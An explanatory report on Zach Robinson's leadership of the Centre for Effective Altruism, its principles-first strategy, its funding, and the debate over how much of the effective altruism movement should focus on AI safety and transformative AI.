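# Zach Robinson on the relationship between effective altruism and AI safety

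## Who is Zach Robinson, and what can the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism decide?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how best to help others. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, summarised it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) as the question of how to do the most good with the resources available. Zachary (Zach) Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that organises the movement's main conferences, hosts its online forum and supports its local groups. CEA's *Meet the team* page lists him as CEO, a post he has held since February 2024.

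People who ask EA's question arrive at different answers. A "cause area" is a broad problem that someone might work on, and four come up often: global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity (chiefly preventing pandemics) and AI safety. The work varies widely between them. Singer reports that global health donors have directed $1.4 billion through the charity evaluator GiveWell to programmes that should save more than 340,000 lives. Animal advocates have campaigned to get hens out of cages. People working on biosecurity and AI safety often describe their aim as reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

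AI became a priority in EA because of how people in the movement compare problems. They ask how much is at stake, whether extra effort would help, and how few others are already working on the problem. An AI system much more capable than people, and outside their control, might kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If that is even moderately likely, the stakes include everyone alive and, for those who count them, all later generations. When EA took the subject up, hardly anyone else was working on it. The argument rests on predictions about technology that many members, including Robinson for some years, found far-fetched. Many people in the movement still work on malaria or farmed animals.

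### From consulting to CEA

Robinson started out as a management consultant at Bain and Company. In his own account, *Management consultant turned nonprofit CEO*, he left because helping wealthy companies make more money did not motivate him. He moved to a start-up, and then a friend from college suggested a research job at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA work, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. His job was to find new problems in global health for the funder to work on, though he knew nothing about the field at the time. One problem he worked on was air quality in South Asia, which affects more than a billion people and gets little philanthropic attention.

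Robinson recounts in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that he went on to manage grant programmes in human health and farm animal welfare and, briefly, one in criminal justice reform. By the end he was chief of staff, overseeing teams that directed hundreds of millions of dollars. The grant programmes he names were all outside AI, which is relevant when critics describe CEA as an arm of the AI safety field.

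In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors, and Effective Ventures, the legal umbrella over CEA and several sister organisations, had taken FTX money. Robinson then became chief executive of the American half of Effective Ventures to lead it through the crisis. He later wrote that EA institutions lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work because of the affair. Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate and then announced in *EV updates* that it would turn its projects into independent bodies. CEA was the last to leave. CEA's *What is CEA?* now lists an American charity and two British companies of its own.

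When Effective Ventures chose him for CEA, Robinson also sat on the trust that helps to govern the AI company Anthropic.

### Where CEA touches the balance between causes

CEA finished 2025 with 66 core staff and spent $21.8 million on operations that year, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by Robinson and his then chief of staff, Oscar Howie. About 58,000 people engaged with its programmes at any level, up from 47,000 in 2024, according to *CEA is growing again*. Its programmes are conferences (EA Global and the smaller EAGx events, which local organisers run with its support), student and city groups, the EA Forum, a newsletter, communications, and a community health team that deals with harassment and other interpersonal problems. Since 2025 they have also included a set of grantmaking funds.

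Much of this work involves no choice between causes. Forum moderators do not accept or reject posts according to the cause the writer favours, and the community health team helps anyone who comes to it. CEA does have to choose when it fills a conference's main stages or plans a course, because time spent on AI leaves less for other causes, such as malaria.

In 2022, before Robinson arrived, CEA's *Moderation and Content* set out three considerations for dividing introductory material among causes. Each cause should get enough room to be explained properly, which favours AI over bed nets because the case for bed nets is easier to grasp. The mix should also reflect the views of people deeply involved in EA, and CEA's rough research suggested that they would on average give more than half of EA's future resources to existential risk. But no cause should take up so much of the material that newcomers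 feel they are meant to choose it. As a result, about a third of introductory content dealt with general principles. Of the rest, roughly 50% went to existential risk, 20% to global development, 15% to animal welfare and 15% to other causes. Conference talks in 2022 followed a similar pattern, with somewhat more on animals, although over half of all conference content was not about any single cause.

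The introductory course follows from the same thinking. As Robinson described it in 2024, the first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare to teach EA's principles. The next three covered AI risk, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), and the idea that this century may be the most important in history. The last weeks covered less common causes and thinking for oneself.

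Robinson has said that he roughly agrees with most of the 2022 rules but expects to depart from them in places. One difference is that the rules give little weight to the opinions of CEA's own staff, whereas Robinson put staff opinion first when he listed what shapes CEA's priorities, because employees make judgement calls all the time. His account is probably closer to what happens in practice. An events manager who is required to set personal views aside when planning a programme still has to decide which of two speakers to invite.

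CEA has less direct influence through admissions. Its staff decide who attends EA Global, and they look at how well applicants understand EA's principles and act on them. Applicants who work on unusual causes can get in if they make a good case for their work. CEA also has the largest events team in the movement, so it can put on specialist meetings that others could not manage alone. It has supported two summits on existential security and one on effective giving.

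Public messaging has been the weakest of these tools so far, mostly because the communications team is small. It had one full-time member at the start of 2025, aimed for seven and ended the year with three. Messaging can still draw a little attention. After the United States cut its foreign aid, the *New York Times* quoted Robinson recommending donations to GiveWell, and GiveWell saw a small rise in visitors to its website.

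CEA took on this grantmaking in July 2025, when it merged with EA Funds, which pools donations by cause and has specialists pick the grants. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, while the funds for global health, EA infrastructure and the long-term future kept running without full-time heads. CEA planned to relaunch the long-term future fund under a new name. Its staff list now includes the head of a Transformative AI Fund (transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did). The same list has seven people at the Animal Welfare Fund and one at the AI fund. Headcount is a poor guide to how much money each fund will give away, but it does mean that CEA's own grantmaking does not lean towards AI as its course does.

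### Who pays

Most of CEA's money has come from Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry, by August 2022 CEA had received over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $14 million from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm. The Future Fund's support ended when FTX collapsed. In 2024 Robinson wrote that the majority of CEA's funding came from a single Open Philanthropy team, which builds up the fields working on global catastrophic risks, mainly risks from new technologies. Giving What We Can's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page also mentions grants from Longview, another grantmaker.

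Robinson acknowledged that this limits his choices. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and he noted that CEA has to show progress on the measures its funders care about if it wants more money later. CEA gave its 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area a theme of global catastrophic risks. Robinson said this was partly because of the funder's priorities, and also because CEA wanted to experiment with single-cause events and because of the sort of people who usually attend there. The 2025 conference had no such theme.

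A reader who commented on his post added that what CEA can raise money for affects who wants to work there, so staff opinions are not independent of the funder's. That seems right, and Robinson's own years at Open Philanthropy are another tie to the funder. He has made it a goal to widen the funding base for both CEA and EA as a whole.

### "Nobody controls EA"

Robinson described how he saw the job in his opening talk at EA Global in London in 2024. He wanted the movement to make three "journeys": to build institutions that deserve the trust people place in them, to explain itself to outsiders as well as to its own members, and to keep returning to its principles. People kept asking him whether CEA meant to lead the movement. He said he wanted CEA to be its steward, because "nobody controls EA" and nobody could, given how much its members enjoy disagreeing.

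He and Howie explained the word the following year in *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026. They chose it to contrast with ownership. CEA would take responsibility for things that no single organisation has reason to look after, such as the movement's reputation and its dependence on one funder, but it would not make decisions that everyone else had to follow. Others were welcome to run rival forums and conferences. But CEA would also step in where it thought it could do better than whoever was already doing the work, and it would accept friction with the community if it believed the world would benefit.

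The modest version accurately describes Robinson's formal authority. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each decide their own grants, and GiveWell (2017) describes them as separate organisations that allocate their own resources. CEA had no say when 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had also been part of Effective Ventures, shifted its focus to advanced AI in 2025. CEA could only discuss which gaps it might fill. People don't need Robinson's permission to move between jobs in global health and AI. He also answers to a board of three. Its chair runs Animal Charity Evaluators, and another member co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project.

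A dispute in 2026 shows what Robinson can and cannot decide. Manifund, which raises money for EA projects, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm, who had gone to prison for her part in the fraud. The hire caused "considerable uproar", according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Robinson objected publicly, saying that he believed in second chances but that Ellison had not yet earned back the trust that a role with influence over charitable money requires. He also wrote that "nobody runs EA, including CEA", and that Manifund was free to hire whom it liked. He could, however, refuse Manifund a platform in CEA's programmes, including recruiting booths at its events.

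Losing the booth at EA Global is a real penalty for an organisation that finds staff and donors there. CEA has the same kind of power over causes. It cannot stop anyone's work or fund very much of it, but it decides who speaks at its conferences and what beginners read in week four of its course. Nobody controls EA, but CEA has more influence than that suggests, especially over newcomers, who may first encounter the movement through CEA's website and then through its course and conferences.

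### A choice, not an inheritance

Robinson could have changed CEA's direction. When the Effective Ventures boards began looking for a new head in 2023, they appointed a search committee of Claire Zabel, Max Dalton and Michelle Hutchinson. Dalton had run CEA until that February, and Zabel led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking to the EA community. The committee announced that it was "both open to and enthusiastic about" candidates who wanted major changes, such as closing programmes, renaming the organisation or focusing it on particular causes. It would also consider someone who simply built on what was there. Zabel and colleagues reported more than 400 nominations and over 25 applications in *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*. The American and British boards unanimously backed the committee's choice of Robinson, who took no part in their decision.

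A CEA devoted to AI was therefore a real possibility, and the main funder's grantmaker sat on the committee that had invited it. Robinson kept the organisation whole and its mission open to every cause, which he has since called his first major strategic decision as chief executive. He told the London audience that because the committee had been willing to pick a chief executive who focused only on AI, he thought it important to say he was committed to something broader.

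## What does Robinson mean by "principles-first", and how much weight does it give to AI?

Robinson explained his choice in August 2024, six months into the job. He wrote that CEA would promote EA's way of working out how to help others above any particular cause, an approach that he and others call "principles-first". He wrote that "EA is not AI safety" and that it is not longtermism or effective giving either. He values EA for the question of how best to help and the tools for tackling it, and he did not want CEA to give people a fixed answer.

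He also wrote that AI safety had received more attention from CEA than any other cause, and that he expected this to continue. This is compatible with a principles-first approach, since CEA still has to choose what to cover at its conferences and in its course. But a reader could accept everything Robinson says about the principles and still think that CEA devotes too much or too little of its programme to AI.

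### The four principles

Robinson named four principles. Scope sensitivity means taking numbers into account, so that a project that saves a thousand lives matters far more than one that saves ten. Impartiality means helping whoever needs it most, without favouring people who are similar to oneself or close at hand. In practice, this often means helping people in poor countries, animals and future generations. A scout mindset means trying to find out what is true rather than just defending the views one already holds. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money are limited, so people who want to help have to choose how to use them.

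These principles rule out a lot, such as funding the local school simply because it is local, but they do not settle the choice between AI and malaria. Someone who gives full weight to future generations and thinks an AI catastrophe fairly likely will probably choose AI safety, while someone equally impartial who distrusts forecasts about technology may well give to GiveWell's charities.

In a comment that drew a lot of support, a reader who posts as Arepo found the principles too vague to guide anything. To Arepo, recognising tradeoffs sounded like something people do anyway, and scope sensitivity seemed to follow from impartiality. CEA had also listed the same principles for years, so Arepo could not tell from them what CEA would now do.

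Robinson replied that people can follow one principle without another. The Gates Foundation's programme for American schools uses a lot of data and tries to improve education as much as possible, but it probably focuses on the United States because Bill Gates lives there. Animal shelters care about many species, but corporate campaigns probably improve the lives of far more animals per dollar. Arepo answered that a preference for pets is a kind of partiality. That seems right, but the Gates example is enough to show that the principles differ. It doesn't answer Arepo's larger complaint that members still did not know how CEA weighed AI against other risks to the long-term future, or those risks against everything else, and that nobody could work this out from four principles.

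Patrick Gruban noticed that Robinson's list left out "collaborative spirit", which covers honesty, integrity and compassion and was included on an introductory website that CEA had created. Robinson had explained in a footnote that integrity was extremely important to him but that many other communities would embrace it too. That is a fair reason to omit it from a list of what makes EA distinctive, but the omission was odd less than two years after FTX collapsed.

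### Why keep the causes together?

Robinson's main arguments for a community that spans several causes concern who it reaches and how it affects them. Some people ask how they could do more good with their careers or donations before they have a cause in mind, and he worries that outreach for a single cause would never reach them. Once they join, they meet others who share their values but have come to different conclusions, which gives them a reason to question their own. Someone who joins through an anti-malaria campaign is less likely to have that experience.

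As evidence, he cited the 2019 EA survey, in which 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining. He inferred that the total number of people who had switched was probably in the thousands. The high rate in the survey suggests that people in EA do reconsider. It is weaker evidence that they reconsider for good reasons, since they might also switch because their friends have or because the new field has more jobs.

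He also thinks people in different causes learn from each other. AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal welfare campaigners how to approach regulation and how to get AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. Robinson doubts the two groups would have worked together without EA.

A mixed community can also adapt when the world changes. Robinson credits the scout mindset and EA's attention to neglected problems for its early work on pandemics and AI. He thinks a community devoted only to AI safety would cope worse with other questions that new technology may raise, such as whether digital minds can suffer, or how to govern a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). These are odd examples, because people who already work on AI are well placed to take up both. The argument is stronger for problems that nobody has thought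 of yet.

Robinson also gave arguments against this approach. When causes share a community, misconduct by someone in AI safety can damage animal campaigners, and people may criticise an AI researcher for not being vegan. He accepted that critics had a point about EA's lack of diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest. Some members may take the idea of doing the most good to unhealthy extremes. If one cause matters much more than the rest, people could do more good by building expertise and contacts in that field alone.

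Robinson did not claim to have refuted these arguments. He concluded that both approaches should exist, with CEA promoting the principles while other organisations build particular fields, and he had no confidence in sweeping claims that either was much better. This modest position is hard to object to, but it leaves most of the dispute open, because people who want EA to concentrate on AI can agree that someone should promote the principles and still want far fewer people doing it. Robinson explained why CEA in particular should do it only in a footnote, where he said that this had long been CEA's mission and that it already had the staff and programmes.

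Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development through the group PauseAI, wrote one of the warmer replies. She said she had felt increasingly alienated as the community seemed to become only about technical AI safety. She complained that EA had been reluctant to consider new approaches to AI, and that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund hers. If Elmore is right, people can concentrate on AI and still overlook good ways to work on it. She hoped that CEA's commitment to principles would keep people re-examining how to do good.

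### How Robinson changed his mind

Robinson's most detailed evidence is his own story. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and got nowhere. The friend then told him that Open Philanthropy was hiring, and he joined. Even then, Robinson at first regarded AI safety as a delusion of privileged "tech bros" in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought they worried about theoretical risks because these felt close to home and made their own work seem important, while the global poor and caged animals suffered harms more distant from them.

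He changed his mind through many hours of conversation with people who shared his principles but disagreed with him about causes. It mattered to him that many of them were vegans who gave 10% of their income to the global poor, not just engineers hoping to get rich. He now takes AI safety very seriously. In another footnote he wrote that he was inclined to give AI significantly more priority than other existential risks, and that he also cared about AI for other reasons.

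The story is good evidence that a community with several causes can reach someone whom a direct appeal about AI could not. It is weaker evidence that he was right to change his mind, since he was partly persuaded by the character of the people making the argument, and good people can be wrong about technology. It is also only one case, and Robinson allows that the philosophy puts some people off while a particular cause excites them. Yanni Kyriacos, replying to Elmore, guessed that about 75% of people now entering AI safety in Australia and New Zealand had not come from EA. If that rough figure for one region is close to right, AI safety can find plenty of recruits without EA's help.

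Robinson's story ends with AI, so someone who cared only about AI safety could also use it to argue that EA's other causes are useful mainly because they bring in people like him. Robinson seems to have anticipated this argument. He wrote that he hoped CEA's work would help humanity navigate advanced AI, but that this was not his only reason for promoting EA's principles. He still felt uncertain about how to compare causes, and he thought people in EA made valuable contributions to animal welfare and human health.

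### How much of the programme goes to AI?

Robinson supported his remark about AI's share with figures from the 2023 EA Global conferences. Across the three main stages, 33% of the content covered matters common to all causes, such as skills or how to choose between problems. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare, which is about 43%, 14% and 10% of the total.

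AI's share must be lower than 43%, because existential risk also includes pandemics and nuclear war. Robinson did not give separate figures. Counting the meetups and workshops away from the main stages also raises the share of general content.

The split is close to CEA's 2022 rules for introductory material, which reserved 15% of cause-specific content for less common causes and gave existential risk about 59% of the rest. The 2023 conferences, held before Robinson arrived, leaned a little further towards existential risk but mostly continued an existing policy.

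CEA went much further with its Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks, held about two weeks before he started. It had 820 attendees, according to *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 Global Catastrophic Risks*. The feedback included a complaint that the event focused too much on AI compared with other catastrophic risks. This is only one complaint, but it hints that AI takes up much of the "existential risk" category in practice. A reader also asked whether CEA had considered an AI safety event without EA's name on it, which might attract far more people. Most of the events team personally leaned towards catastrophic risks, although the team had also explored a conference on global health and wellbeing and, more lightly, one on farmed animals.

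CEA did not repeat the theme. In September 2024, Ollie Base of CEA's events team wrote that CEA had no plans for another EA Global on catastrophic risks but would keep looking into events for particular causes. Before the February 2025 conference, a reader asked on the EA Forum whether EA Global was back to including everything, because people who wanted careers in global health or animal welfare were asking whether to go. Robinson replied that no planned EA Global, including that one, had a cause focus, and that CEA would love to have those people attend. Their uncertainty, months after the themed event, shows a drawback of giving a flagship event a theme.

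Dropping the theme does not show how the talks are now divided among causes. Robinson and Howie reported on growth, satisfaction and costs for 2025 but did not break down content by cause, so their report does not show whether AI's share has risen or fallen since 2023. In the 2024 post, Robinson said that he did not yet have a clear view of the correct balance and would not be surprised if the weights changed. He sometimes worried that the emphasis on AI could go too far, though he did not say at what point, and he wanted people in all of EA's main causes to feel that others valued their work.

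### Who decides the balance?

Robinson says three groups shape CEA's priorities: its staff, its funders and people who have thought a lot about how to compare causes. All three favour work on reducing existential risk. In an informal 2023 survey, staff most often chose reducing existential risk as a key priority, followed by reducing existential risk from AI in particular. CEA's main funder leaned the same way.

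Robinson was least comfortable about deferring to experts. He thought it could become circular, even though listening to people with more expertise seems humble when CEA has little of its own in comparing causes. If CEA surveyed the people at the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only gathering for people in senior EA roles, and found that they favoured work on existential risk, organisers could cite the result as a reason to invite more people who do that work. The next survey would then find even more support. Robinson added in a footnote that experts in comparing causes may be people with a taste for esoteric conclusions, and that highly involved members tend to be those who already agree with EA's current ideas.

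Robinson thought CEA did not need to settle how much weight the experts should get, because staff and funders already leaned the same way as the experts. This is the weakest step in the post, since agreement between the three groups is reassuring only if they reached their views separately. Jason, the reader who had linked staff opinions to the funder's, added that the staff whom the money attracts then influence which experts CEA defers to. The apparent consensus could therefore reflect one funder's preferences.

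Jason also pointed out that existential risk did not become more important when Bankman-Fried started giving money away, or less important when people found out what he had done. Funders may have good reasons to pay more for talent in some fields than in others, but newcomers can easily mistake the amount of money for a judgement about importance. Jason recommended that CEA tell people early on which of its choices have tactical or financial reasons, and that nobody assess community organisers by which causes their members choose. He also thought that a funder that wants to build up the existential risk field should call the work by that name.

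In an earlier comment, Jason compared CEA to a Centre for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The centre hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its main conferences to it. Jason thought all of this would be fine if the centre had a different name.

Robinson had done some of what Jason wanted by stating openly who funded CEA and what that ruled out. He also wanted to run more events on animal welfare and global health, but he expected obstacles. Funders differ in how much they will pay for community building, the team had limited time, and in some cases staff were not interested. Jason would expect a funder's influence to show up particularly in what interests staff. Few students in the fourth week of the introductory course will see a frank account of CEA's finances in a long Forum post.

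### Should CEA copy its members' priorities?

Robinson thinks it would be wrong to escape this circle by asking EA's members and dividing attention as they would, because they have not all given the question equal thought and many will change their minds. Copying them would also imply that CEA exists solely to serve the community, when its main goal is to improve the world. He wrote that he viewed the community as "CEA's team, not its customers".

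The choice matters for AI's share. According to a commenter on *Is EA half AI?*, 31% of people in a 2024 survey of EA named AI risk as their top cause and 29% named global poverty and health, though another way of averaging the answers puts global health slightly ahead. A conference that followed those numbers would give AI and global health about equal room. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) also found that, for each cause, at least half of respondents to the 2024 EA survey thought it should receive significant resources or more. Following members' preferences would therefore probably have meant more global health content than CEA offered in 2023. However, AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes to have gained support steadily since the survey first included them.

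Several readers disliked the remark about the team. Arepo thought it sounded like a way to avoid ever answering criticism. AGB observed that four of CEA's five programmes work by providing services to members, who are customers in the sense that parishioners are customers of their church. AGB thought CEA should change its name if it would not accept that role. Habryka, who had run EA Global for roughly its first two years, argued that CEA has much of its power because people see it as the community's representative, and that they gave it this power on condition that it act on their behalf.

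Jason took a position in between. In Jason's view, CEA may choose its conference speakers as it sees fit, provided it cooperates with anyone who wants to hold events around the same dates, because other people are free to organise a better conference. Jason thought CEA had a stronger duty to the community at universities, which usually have room for only one EA group. By that reasoning, members have a weaker claim to influence the main stage at EA Global than to influence what students hear in a campus group.

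Robinson replied that the language of teams and customers had confused people, and he suggested putting it aside. He agreed that most of CEA's impact comes through the community, but said that CEA ultimately works for children who might die of malaria, chickens in cages and anyone whom an existential catastrophe might kill or prevent from existing. CEA therefore judges its conferences mainly by how many people make good career changes, and it had cut back on meals and snacks even though attendees might enjoy the events less. He thought that if anyone was a customer, it was the donors. A reader replied that this missed the complaint, which was that members wanted their views about how to do good to count alongside those of staff and donors. That seems fair, because someone who asks for more talks on malaria is expressing a view about how to do good, rather than asking for a more enjoyable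 event.

David Moss, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked whether Robinson objected only to counting every member equally, and would let members' views influence CEA if people who had thought harder about the question counted for more. Robinson said he probably would, as one piece of evidence among many, but he still worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy. If EA organisations provide events and jobs for some causes, people who favour those causes will find it easier to get involved, so members' opinions will partly reflect the organisations' earlier decisions. Moss shared the worry but expected staff, donors and chosen experts to hold an even narrower range of views, so self-selection would be a stronger reason to discount their views than members' views.

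## Should effective altruism reorganise itself around transformative AI?

In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI. This raised the question of whether the rest of the effective altruism movement should do the same if transformative AI is close.

People in EA have suggested four responses. Some would make EA mainly an AI movement. Others would leave AI to the field of AI safety, which now has its own institutions, and return to global health and animal welfare. Robinson wants to keep a community with several causes. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found both the movement and CEA, proposed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that EA take on a much wider range of problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause.

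### AI, the older causes, or both

The most sweeping argument for concentrating on AI came from RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. In a comment on MacAskill's post, RobertM predicted that once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) exists, people will no longer control what happens, whether the result is good or bad. In RobertM's view, most other work on the long-term future therefore matters only if it helps make that AI friendly. Nearly all of this reasoning depends on the prediction, which RobertM admitted to asserting without argument.

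In 2022 Claire Zabel, who later sat on the committee that chose Robinson, had argued on more practical grounds that people recruiting for work on existential risk should talk more about the risks and about transformative technology, and less about EA and longtermism. Someone can want to prevent an AI catastrophe without first accepting a philosophy of doing good. But in October 2025 Zabel agreed with MacAskill that the shift away from EA had since gone too far.

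A commenter called idea21 argued for the older causes. Scientists agree far less about AI safety than about climate change, idea21 said, so ordinary members have to rely on the brilliance of leaders whose success they can't assess, whereas nobody doubts that people in poor countries suffer from things that a little money could prevent. Another commenter, Yarrow, put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1% and feared that EA was risking its reputation, and money for GiveWell's charities, on a poorly examined forecast. Yarrow relied partly on how badly AI did at economically valuable work, and progress in 2026 has made that point out of date. idea21's argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Its weakness is that a problem can be very important even if donors find it hard to tell who is solving it.

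The commenter zdgroff preferred a mixture of causes because it shows that EA's principles are flexible and leave room for disagreement, and would worry if more than 50–60% of the discussion were about AI. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, similarly wanted EA to be for anyone who cares deeply about doing good, with the facts about AI left open to debate. A mixed community would also have plenty to do if AI progress stalled.

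### What CEA chose

In their March 2025 strategy for CEA, Robinson and Howie had already said that it would put EA's principles first "rather than becoming an AI org". They had spent 2024 strengthening CEA and deliberately put off trying to expand the community. Over the next two years, they wanted EA to grow, improve its public image and find more sources of funding, while CEA became stronger as an organisation.

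They argued that with more members, more people would donate or change careers, and that growth would show funders and outsiders that EA had recovered from FTX. They thought CEA could still shape the public's opinion of EA because most people knew little about it. They also believed that depending on one dominant funder was dangerous for the whole community, and that many good projects were short of money anyway.

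Robinson and Howie gave almost no reasons for their decision about AI. They mentioned AI near the end, in a list of achievements that included early warnings about pandemics and AI, $100 million in funding to tackle lead exposure, and the release of hundreds of millions of hens from cages. They did not say when they expected transformative AI. This is a serious gap because their plan relies on recruitment, which takes years to produce results. They warned that some of the work might not show results until the end of 2026.

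One reader added an AI-related argument for growth: if AI safety keeps drawing talented people away from the rest of EA, EA has to recruit faster to stay healthy. But the same reader saw a tension between growth and putting principles first, because fewer people share EA's principles than care about one of its causes, and a movement that grows quickly has less time to teach newcomers its principles. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that there were plenty of suitable people to find. Research at New York University suggested that over five times as many students were sympathetic to EA as were both sympathetic to it and familiar with it.

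### The gap that 80,000 Hours left

Howie responded to 80,000 Hours on CEA's behalf. He said that CEA's approach had not changed, but that the leaders of 80,000 Hours were applying EA's principles by responding to new information. CEA might disagree with some details, he said, but it accepted that reducing AI risk was critically important and that making progress fast enough would require hard trade-offs. He was sad that such a capable team would be less directly involved in looking after EA, but excited to see what it could do with a narrower focus.

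This is consistent with a principles-first approach, which allows any organisation to conclude that AI matters most. Howie said CEA chose differently because he thought it could do the most good by increasing the number of people who apply EA's principles. That division of labour makes sense, but it left people who wanted careers advice and had not yet chosen a cause with one fewer place to go.

Robinson said he wanted there to be careers resources that did not favour any cause. He doubted that CEA should host them for now, because it had other priorities and lacked the staff to write careers articles or advise people. He thought Probably Good, a careers organisation, was well suited to do much of this work, and that the EA Opportunity Board, which CEA had recently started running, might list more jobs across causes. He also praised 80,000 Hours for its openness, which let other organisations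 see what it had stopped doing.

CEA later did a little more than this suggested. In their 2026 progress report, Robinson and Howie described a new four-day online course for people who wanted to move into high-impact careers, and listed the opportunities board among programmes that would not otherwise exist. The course and the board fill part of the gap, but neither is a substitute for a large careers advice service.

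### MacAskill's wider agenda

MacAskill had noticed that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. Some people working on AI now regarded EA as a "legacy movement" that had done its job by recognising the importance of AI about ten years early and could now fade away. MacAskill disagreed with them, and also with those who wanted to go back to EA's original causes.

He wanted EA to help society through the whole transition to a world with AGI. Some of this work concerns the AI systems themselves, including whether they have welfare that people should protect and whether they should simply follow instructions or have a virtuous character of their own. Some concerns power, because a small group might use AI to stage a coup, or people might gradually lose influence without one. He also listed AI-driven persuasion, the protection of democracy and the governance of space.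 Existing causes would continue, but he thought AI should change how people approach them. A development specialist, for instance, could study how the global poor might benefit from the transition.

MacAskill suggested giving at least 30% of EA's teaching material to causes outside AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health. This would be a big change from CEA's 2022 rules, which gave less common causes much less room. He also suggested that about half of EA's online debate cover the AI transition. About 15% of members might work mainly on the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more.

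MacAskill's main reason was that the other problems were neglected. AI safety has fellowships that train recruits, and some employers offer starting packages of around $1 million a year including shares, but hardly anyone was training people for the other problems. He also thought that EA had become intellectually adrift, and that these unanswered questions would attract clever people back to it. Nick Laing, a commenter, agreed that EA needed new ideas but thought MacAskill had undervalued the people carrying out old ones. GiveWell, for example, had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy.

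Toby Ord, another philosopher who helped to start EA, used arithmetic to show why even people who think an AI takeover very likely should care about how well the future goes if it is avoided. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a takeover and, if people avoid it, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's value. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%. Halving both risks would raise it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and would probably be easier.

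The result depends on the second problem being as bad as the first. MacAskill replied with a case in which the risk of takeover is still 90% but the other problems destroy only half of the remaining value, so the future is worth 5% of its potential. Eliminating the takeover risk raises this to 50%, while halving both problems raises it to only 41%. He still favoured working on both, since halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one. That seems right, as long as people know how to make progress on the second problem.

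Wei Dai, who once worked in cryptography research, doubted that they would. Protecting AI welfare may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require philosophical advances that take decades. Dai thought at least one of these problems would probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development. A movement formed to solve them might also make a pause harder, because its members' jobs and status would depend on believing in their own solutions.

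MacAskill answered that short delays could help a great deal, because he thinks going from six months to a year of preparation is worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. Dai replied that several problems might all have to be solved for the future to go well, in which case partial progress on each could achieve little. Another commenter, cb, argued that these fields have few mentors and little feedback, so newcomers could easily achieve nothing or even do harm. MacAskill had already acknowledged that the fields could not yet absorb many people, and he expected most of those interested to start in other careers and switch later.

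### Did CEA take up the proposal?

MacAskill strongly agreed with putting principles first, but he worried that people could use the phrase as cover for promoting the same old causes. He compared EA to Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups in any industry if it expects them to make money. Recently, about 90% of its companies had been working on AI. EA could be just as open and still give most of its attention to one area, but he thought it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to see the world through AI.

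Robinson could accept nearly all of this, because he already expected AI to receive more attention than any other cause. The main difference is that MacAskill gave specific figures for how the curriculum should change, whereas the 2025 strategy gave none. MacAskill also had the impression that EA's communications staff wanted to play down AI, which he considered a mistake because EA had recognised AI's importance so early. The strategy barely mentioned AI, which fits that impression, though in 2024 Robinson had been open about AI's large share of attention.

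Toby Tremlett, who works on the EA Forum for CEA, replied that he loved the post and asked how the Forum could encourage more discussion of governing a world with AGI. MacAskill thanked Robinson and Howie in his acknowledgements, so they probably knew about his argument before he published it. Neither seems to have replied in public.

MacAskill also thought EA should now put more effort into improving its culture than into growing. He illustrated this with a standard economic formula, V = A × K^α × L^(1−α). V is the good that EA does, K is its money and L is its members' work. A is its culture, institutions and knowledge, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters compared with work. As K and L grow, the same improvement in A produces more good.

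In this simple version, though, improving A by 10% does as much good as increasing both money and work by 10%. Improving culture does more good only if the model includes diminishing returns. MacAskill thought it should, because the best opportunities are taken first and extra money and work then achieve less. Even then, the formula doesn't show whether improving culture by 10% is easier than gaining 10% more members. His stronger argument was that if transformative AI is close, people who join now may have only a few years to contribute, while existing members can change what they do much sooner.

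### Robinson's position as AI advanced

According to a summary of *Three journeys for effective altruism*, Robinson predicted in London in 2024 that AI safety would remain the most featured cause. His 2025 opening talk there, *From feelings to action*, was mostly about EA's image. He wanted to show that its members make spreadsheets because they care about others, not because they are cold.

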